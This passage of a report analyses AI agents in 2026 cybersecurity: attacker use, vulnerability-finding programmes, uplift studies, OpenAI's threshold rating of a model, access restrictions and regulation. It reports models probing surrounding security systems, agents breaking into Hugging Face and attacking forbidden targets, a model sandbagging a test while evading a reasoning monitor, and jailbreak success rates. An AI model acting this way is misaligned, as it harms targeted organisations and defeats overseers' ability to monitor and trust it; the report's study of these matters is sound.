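The break-in is evidence of what agents can do to a real company, which a test range cannot provide. It doesn't show that criminals can do the same, because they may not have the models, the computing power or the willingness to run 700 agents without control. It also doesn't show what an agent typically does when given a hacking task, since most of the agents OpenAI started did not take part.

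### Use and added harm

Attackers use AI agents in real operations, and some of those operations succeed. How much harm AI has added is harder to establish, because many of the victims might have lost their data without it.

Unit 42 reported a ransom case in which an attacker used AI agents to do in under ten hours what Unit 42 estimated was two weeks of human work. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker used more than 50 techniques, none especially new. Part of the evidence for AI's role was the attacker's boast during the ransom negotiations, when the attacker had a reason to exaggerate. But investigators also found signs of several agents working in parallel, so the boast was probably true.

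Two weeks may be the wrong comparison, however. Vectra AI, a security company, compared this case with an attack in which a criminal group used no AI and went from first access to the final stage in under 17 hours. The two attacks were different, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of AI. But it suggests that a skilled group in a hurry would not need two weeks even without AI. Agents may save such a group hours rather than days, though a less skilled attacker could gain much more.

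Overall statistics are also inconclusive. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026, the US cybersecurity agency added 246 flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited, one more than in all of 2025. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. But a consumer privacy group counted about 10% fewer data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

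These figures are compatible. Attackers can exploit more flaws without causing more breaches, for instance if defenders stop more of the attacks. The breach count also ends in June, before the campaigns that Unit 42 studied. A rise in exploited flaws could also have causes other than AI, such as better detection, which would make more attacks visible.

The damage is even harder to measure. The privacy group recorded 343 million exposures of personal data for the half-year, and about 80% of them come from one breach, of the education platform Canvas. The Canvas figure, 275 million, is an unverified claim by the attackers, while public filings confirm about 18,400 people affected. The half-year total is 343 million using the attackers' figure and about 68 million using the confirmed one. This difference is far larger than any effect of AI one could hope to find in the data.

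The specialists Stevenson interviewed thought that ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws had increased, but that an overall rise in cyberattacks could not be calculated because records were incomplete and disclosure rules were changing. Even a reliable total would not show how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI. The evidence so far supports the view that agents make some attacks faster and cheaper, and it is reasonable to expect more attacks as a result, but there is no sound basis for estimating how much more money or data victims have lost.

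## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Records of attacks don't include the break-ins that defenders prevented by fixing a flaw first. A fair comparison also has to cover the flaws defenders have found with AI, how quickly they fix them, and how much the same models help attackers.

### What Project Glasswing found

The most detailed evidence on the defenders' side comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The true figures are probably higher, because flaws can take time to appear in public records.

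Higher spending could account for part of the rise. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free model use, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, added more. A company that searches its code much harder will find more flaws even with its existing tools. Isolating the effect of Mythos would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget, and Epoch AI had no such comparison.

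According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is more impressive because Opus 4.6 went first and should have had easier flaws to find, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Mozilla thought Mythos was as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

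Palo Alto Networks said the best models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The company and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, both found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, but it also published more than five times its usual number of fixes in one release.

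### One flaw in curl, then dozens

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes a much less impressive result in *curl up 2026 summary*. In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the team a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

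Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He also said modern AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older automated ones.

Epoch AI and the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* point out that people had already checked curl exceptionally well. Other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* for October 17, 2025 that two of these tools had raised 809 issues, about 15% of which were real problems. He thought the team had mostly done the easy fixes.

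That explanation now looks incomplete, because curl still had many flaws. Five weeks after the Mythos report, eighteen were waiting for the next release, according to *Daniel's week* for June 12, 2026. By November the team had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, roughly 50 of them after the end of May. One of the 81, announced in October, was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. For all of 2025, stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* (2026) lists nine flaws.

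Some of these flaws may be in code written since the scan, but most probably are not. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the security start-up AISLE alone found six of the year's curl flaws. The Mythos scan therefore seems to have missed many flaws that other people and tools later found. A single scan with few results is weak evidence that a program is secure and equally weak evidence of what a model could find with more effort.

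A newer Anthropic service had the opposite fault. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how it reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl on 5 November. The team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that the suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but few of those problems mattered for security. (The team had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.)

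The maintainers still have to read every report. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The team stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover.

### From discovery to a repaired machine

Anthropic has also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for 22 May 2026 show how few of the apparently serious flaws had got through each stage:

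| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | about 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that only the model had rated, because some maintainers asked for reports straight away.)

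The number of fixes, 75, is low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. That average presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, so it will rise as the remaining ones are fixed.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they don't have to write to a volunteer maintainer and wait. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

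In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. The company had a reasonable excuse for withholding details at that point, because researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

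The excuse was weaker by the end of the summer, about five months after the project began. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list of findings. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but the list contained only 2,736 and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, which is still under 2% of the claimed findings.

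Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of checked findings are real, because the company had withdrawn 245 findings on the list, more than it had marked as fixed. But those withdrawals are only 9% of the list, so they don't show that most findings are wrong. The severity ratings are a clearer problem. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Any headline count based on Claude's ratings probably exaggerates how many serious flaws it found.

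Someone else may find a flaw before it is reported. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. Attackers could also find some of the unreported flaws.

A finished fix still has to reach users. The flaw that Mythos found in curl was due to be fixed in a release in late June, about seven weeks after the report. Operating system developers then have to adopt the change. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, a page tracking another curl flaw, lists the development version of Debian as fixed but Debian 12 and 13, which people run on working servers, as vulnerable. That flaw affects only programs that use an unusual combination of features, which may explain the delay.

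Many programs also contain their own copy of curl. Around the time of *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg described a meeting with a huge American power company that had found an outdated, vulnerable copy on a Windows machine and wanted help upgrading it. The curl team couldn't help, because only the maker of the program that installed the copy could safely replace it. The company first had to work out which program that was.

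Attackers often need less time than this. A threat summary from Tech Jacks Solutions mentions a flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, that attackers exploited within 48 hours of its disclosure. It also cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, in which exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of cases.

The Cloud Security Alliance says that attackers exploit 28.3% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure. This is probably a share of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at all, and it may include zero-days that they were using before disclosure. It can't be a share of all vulnerabilities if attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of them. Good 2026 data on the typical delay between disclosure and exploitation are still lacking.

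More discoveries can hurt an organisation that is slow to install updates, as a rough calculation shows. A company that updates once a month waits about 15 days on average to install a fix. If attackers need two days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for about 13 days for each flaw they exploit. If its suppliers publish 3.6 times as many serious fixes and attackers exploit the same share of them, it will have 3.6 times as many such periods. But each fix also removes a flaw that an attacker might have found and used in secret. A company that updates within a day gets that benefit with little of the added exposure.

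### How much AI helps people break in

Unlike Glasswing, controlled studies can show how much the same models would help an attacker, by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study from November. The researchers paired 40 people with similar penetration-testing experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model that rarely refuses such work. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

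| Measure | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Median number of actions against forbidden targets | 5.5 | 0 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without it. The agent found more than most people but never got past the outer part of the network, so human guidance seems to have mattered most for going deeper. A second run of the agent might have gone differently.

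Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked at least one system they had been told to leave alone, compared with two of those without it. This is a serious problem for a hired tester, because it can break a contract or disrupt a business. Criminals don't have such limits, so the tool is a little more useful to them than to testers.

The effect was much larger than in RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots, by Aguirre and colleagues, where most differences were too small to rule out chance. In that trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, perhaps because it taught them the basics or kept them from giving up. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

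When the same team later had agents solve the challenges for under $20, one model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Sperisen and colleagues note that this saved it time and money. The result suggests that if a company cleans up only partly after one intrusion, the next may be cheaper.

Other studies differ on whether AI closes the gap between beginners and experts. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French research institute EURECOM, found that AI brought beginners up to experts' level at understanding programs without their source code. But AI was least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, because its false alarms worsened people's performance.

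Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in one of its competitions, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that elite teams with AI were 312% faster, while some weaker ones were 12.5% slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was 3.2-fold overall but only 1.7-fold among the top 5%, so AI seems to have helped the best teams mostly by making them faster. The competition did not assign AI at random, and the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

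There seems to be no published controlled study of uplift from the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Existing studies focus on offensive skills. To compare attackers' and defenders' gains properly, researchers would need to run similar trials in which people defend a network with and without AI.

### What small open models can do

Any head start for defenders lasts only until attackers have models of similar ability. AISLE argued in April that much of this ability was already available. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company showed eight small or cheap models a section of code from the operating system FreeBSD in which Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

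Recognising a flaw is the easier part of finding one. Most of the work is deciding where to look and which suspicions to dismiss. After a reader's challenge, AISLE tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, and only one never did. A model that calls all code faulty will flag every real flaw, but in a large program its false alarms would make those flaws hard to pick out.

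*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which models got less help. Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and told them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

AISLE replied with a better experiment. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple scaffold using similarly small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where in the codebase to look. AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment answers much of the objection for the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not claim the same for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

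If AISLE is right, its result may help defenders more than attackers. A maintainer can repair a flaw without writing a working exploit, as Fort points out, but an attacker usually needs one. AISLE's models only discussed how an exploit might work, and Mythos had its clearest lead in writing exploits.

Open-weight models are catching up across the whole range of hacking skills. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, and this still seems to be the latest estimate. If that lag held, an open model should have matched the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026, and one should match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are only extrapolations, but they would leave defenders much less time than many of them take to replace old systems.

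### Who gains, by type of target

For well-maintained software, defenders probably gain more. A company like Mozilla can search its own code before releasing it, fix what it finds and send the update to users quickly. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. curl's experience is a reason to be cautious about predicting when that might happen. Stenberg saw diminishing returns in October 2025, but the following year brought a record number of flaws. Nearly all of them were minor, though, and might be of little use to an attacker.

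The advantage also depends on having enough people to make repairs. Since 26 October the curl team has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

When suppliers find flaws in their products, ordinary companies benefit only after they install the fixes. Until then, attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw. Companies that update within days and watch their networks will probably be better off, but those that take a month or more will probably be worse off for at least the next year or two, while suppliers work through the backlog of flaws.

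AI can also help these companies find weaknesses they can fix without a supplier. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI describes using models to look for mistakes in its own cloud settings. But a small company may have no one to act on the results. Most small companies were also outside Project Glasswing, even after Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

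Attackers gain most clearly against equipment that is rarely updated, such as old industrial controllers and hospital devices. Much of this equipment shares code with newer products. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in that code, the newer products get an update, but the old devices keep the flaw, which is now public. Their owners can isolate them from the rest of the network, monitor them closely or replace them, but better tools for finding flaws do little to make these measures cheaper.

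## Risk thresholds and restricted access at the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld the full hacking abilities of some of their strongest models from most users. They decide which restrictions a model needs partly by testing it. OpenAI has explained its decision about GPT-6 Astra in detail.

### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company's own rules require stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for hacking, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. (*Hardened* means that someone has added protections to a system and closed the easy ways in.) A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

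- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every level of severity in many important real-world systems that are hardened, and turn them into working exploits.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because an insider could misuse it or the model could cause harm by itself.

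The thresholds cover only *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could therefore be useful to a ransomware gang without reaching either threshold.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do, it tests a version that rarely refuses requests and uses the best scaffolds available. Experts may then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

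Under the framework, the rating depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence rather than on any single score. A fixed pass mark would work badly because hacking tests saturate so quickly. For instance, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench could not show that Astra met the first condition, because that test gives the agent flaws that people have already found. But outsiders can't easily check this kind of judgement.

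### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had treated its newest models as High in hacking capability since February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework allows for such early warnings because it calls for work on safeguards to start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

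The company said it was isolating its test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of its weights. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet the new security rules.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that rating. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work.

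Some of the delay came instead from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had taken no part in the break-in. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, after bringing in new security requirements and four days before announcing the Critical rating.

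The 2025 framework requires more than a partial pause. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may have followed this rule, because it had not yet rated Astra Critical in August and had judged the safeguards sufficient by September. But the 2025 framework did not specify what a Critical standard would require, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI met a standard it had set beforehand or developed one while it was already using the model internally.

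OpenAI designed the safeguards around three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar breach of the international financial system. They also had to deal with the possibility of Astra attacking something without being asked.

The results on that second danger were mixed. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) calls this a real decline.

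The decline could also make future ratings less reliable, because a capability test measures a model's ability only if the model does its best. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and deliberate failure can't explain a rating based on high scores. But if a later model scores just below a threshold, OpenAI will be less sure that the low score reflects low ability.

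### What counts as a hardened target

The most direct evidence for the Critical rating is Astra's attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system, which OpenAI's experts supervised. But Irregular, which tested the same model in cooperation with OpenAI, wrote that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

These findings can both be accurate. Astra had up to 64 helper agents in OpenAI's tests and spent 41 hours on the browser, while Irregular does not say how long its agents worked on each target or how much computing they used. A difference in effort could matter a great deal. If one attempt on a hardened target had a 5% chance of success, a tester who tried once would almost always see a failure, but 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. (Astra's helpers shared the work rather than making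 64 separate attempts, so this only illustrates how strongly effort can affect the result.)

The two sets of targets also differed. OpenAI picked two products. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges, but the firm does not say how many it considers fully hardened. If only a few are, zero successes would be weak evidence that Astra can't beat such targets.

Finally, "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". OpenAI's table of thresholds defines neither "hardened" nor "reasonably hardened", and experts can misjudge how well protected a target is, as OpenAI's did with the first copy of the browser they gave Astra. Astra later succeeded against the official version, which has the protections ordinary users get, but a cautious organisation could add more, for example by running the browser on a machine that holds nothing valuable. The operating system attack also started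 from an account on the machine, so an attacker would first need to gain that access by other means.

The published evidence doesn't quite meet a strict reading of the first condition, because two products are not "many" systems, even with the zero-days that Irregular reported in a database, a browser and a phone. OpenAI also describes the rating in softer terms than its framework uses. In its summary, it writes that Astra can exploit new flaws across many "well-protected" systems "without a person guiding each step", where the framework says "hardened" and "without human intervention". The rating is best understood as a judgement that a model able to exploit new flaws in two products could do so in others.

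That judgement seems reasonable, partly because overrating Astra would do less harm than underrating it. If OpenAI rated the model too high, it delayed a product and inconvenienced some customers, but rating it too low could have led the company to release it with safeguards too weak for what it can do.

The Zero Energy results, which AISI published three months later, are more relevant to the second condition because Astra was given only a goal and took over a network with no planted route. They give the rating some support from outside the company. But nobody was defending the network and some of its protections were off, so it is debatable whether Zero Energy was a hardened target in OpenAI's sense.

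### Three ways to limit access

A company can restrict who uses a model, which requests the model answers, or both. Anthropic took the simplest approach with Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing. Attackers outside the project could not send the model requests, so Anthropic did not have to distinguish strangers' harmful requests from legitimate ones. The restriction also excluded nearly all defenders.

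In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. This is less disruptive than a refusal for defenders whose requests trigger the safeguards by mistake, because they still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The protection depends on recognising dangerous requests and on the weaker model being unable to do much harm with them.

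OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted users a version of the model with looser safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users that seldom refuses authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier gives partners a more advanced security model.

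Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Anyone who uses Daybreak Blue must turn on extra protection for their account. OpenAI also says it is taking steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and from high-risk countries.

OpenAI's system card shows how much difference the programme makes to what a user can get done:

| Type of task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
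|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar pattern, with 5% and 90% on the exploit tasks. For this kind of work, a user's level of access matters far more than the choice between the two models. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI vetting users well and on those users keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI lists the takeover of a trusted account among the threats it plans for. Daybreak Blue does not remove all limits. With Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test covering a wider range of advanced hacking.

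### What a refusal rate measures

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The jailbreaks therefore succeeded almost five times as often on Sol as on Astra, a statistically significant difference.

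The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, though. Other AI models wrote the prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra had also trained against similar attacks. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data.

The test prompts are much trickier than most real requests, and the test covers only the model's own refusals, so the 91.5% figure does not mean that 8.5% of criminals' requests get through. On the public service, automated monitors also check conversations about hacking and can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps making suspicious requests.

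A persistent attacker could still succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much lower, because the attempts are unlikely to be independent and each failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. But people can also invent new jailbreaks for Astra that a fixed set of prompts doesn't include. OpenAI ran a second test that is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The attacking model adapted to Astra's replies, and OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

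A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm the other answers could do. One good answer might supply the step an attacker was missing, even if the rest are wrong. OpenAI therefore asked outside testers to check how much forbidden help each jailbreak unlocked and whether the model was still good at hacking afterwards. Four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found some that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. Unlike the outside testers, the search had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

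OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". The 91.5% figure is good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor, but it can't be used to predict how many attackers will succeed.

### Blocked defensive work

A model could reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing everything, so the rate has to be weighed against the legitimate work that the safeguards prevent. The 2.4% in the table above is a measure of that lost work. Defenders often need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is real and how urgently to fix it, but those with standard access to Astra will almost never get one.

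Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said the abilities would help defenders, but that without the right safeguards "they could also make attackers more effective".

The safeguards can also interrupt people who are not doing security work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software sends the task to the model, the task stops. OpenAI says this is more friction than it ultimately wants, and that it plans to reduce it and expand Daybreak.

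Whether that answer is adequate depends on how quickly OpenAI does so. Waiting a few weeks does little harm if nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. If attackers get a comparable model while many defenders are still waiting, the restrictions will have delayed repairs without protecting anyone.

### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose many of the tests, assessed the safeguards and made the final decision to release Astra. It earns money from releasing models, so it has a reason to find its safeguards sufficient. The Critical rating is less suspect because it brought delays and extra costs, though it also advertised how powerful the model is.

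OpenAI cites its outside testers, and in August it promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations. In a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments.

Outside testing can catch mistakes that a company would miss or prefer to ignore, but only if the testers have enough time and access. AISI examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on the safeguards because the full version could help attackers. That risk justifies withholding the full report from the public, but not from an outside auditor bound by confidentiality, and governments have begun to press for such audits.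 If auditors can only advise, however, the company would still make the final decision.

### Who gets in

Restricted access favours organisations that an AI company already knows or can easily check. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complains that OpenAI shipped Astra without the part that earned its rating: "Everybody now has a model you're not allowed to use." A hospital or a small town's water company may need the tools more than a large bank does, but it has less time to apply for them and fewer people who can use them.

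OpenAI's main reply, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, came on the day it released Astra. The programme commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services, in the US and elsewhere. The training and support matter because many of these organisations have no one to act on a list of flaws. The value of the $1 billion is harder to judge. If OpenAI counts the subsidised access at its normal prices, the programme will cost the company less than that, and the money could reach many small organisations or mostly a few large ones.

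OpenAI also decides who qualifies for the subsidy. Defenders it turns down, perhaps because of the country they work in, may have to rely on a weaker model or one from a rival.

### Models that nobody can restrict

None of these measures affects an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. If AISI's estimate of how far open models lag is right, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, with no vetting, monitoring or bans.

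OpenAI argues that restricting access gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. It calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. This is a sound argument for a temporary restriction, provided defenders use the time, but delays in giving them access leave them less time to use.

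A strong open model could also weaken the restrictions on closed ones. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

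The last condition makes sense when both companies control access to their models. It requires very little when the other company's model is open-weight, because almost any monitoring is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

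## What governments have done and what has been proposed

An AI company can rewrite its own safety thresholds or decide that it has met them. Governments can impose rules that a company can't change, though much of what they have done about offensive agents so far is voluntary. Each measure also needs a trigger. Governments can act early if the trigger is a test score, but they may be responding to a false alarm. Waiting for an incident or actual harm gives them better evidence, but too late to protect the first victims.

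| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with a voluntary code of practice | Computing used in training, then serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Computing and company revenue, then certain incidents, most of them harmful |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
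| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Score on a classified hacking test |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None: the promises apply whatever tests find |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | The July break-in at Hugging Face |

### Binding law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how, and names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies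 up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company may therefore have to report an agent's break-in even if nobody is hurt.

The strictest duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers usually have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the kinds it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An agent that breaks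 into a company without hurting anyone counts mainly if it deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers would probably not have to report many smaller losses of control.

New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

All three laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this is the easiest threshold to measure, but that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. It suggests using computing power only to pick out models for a closer look, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed. This approach could still miss some dangerous agents, because a cheap scaffold can bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one, as Booz Allen found.

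These laws would still make sense if benchmarks overstated the risk. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents are a small burden for a large company, and neither duty depends on how well a model scores on hacking benchmarks.

### Testing before release

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. But President Trump's executive order of June 2026 put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking capabilities.

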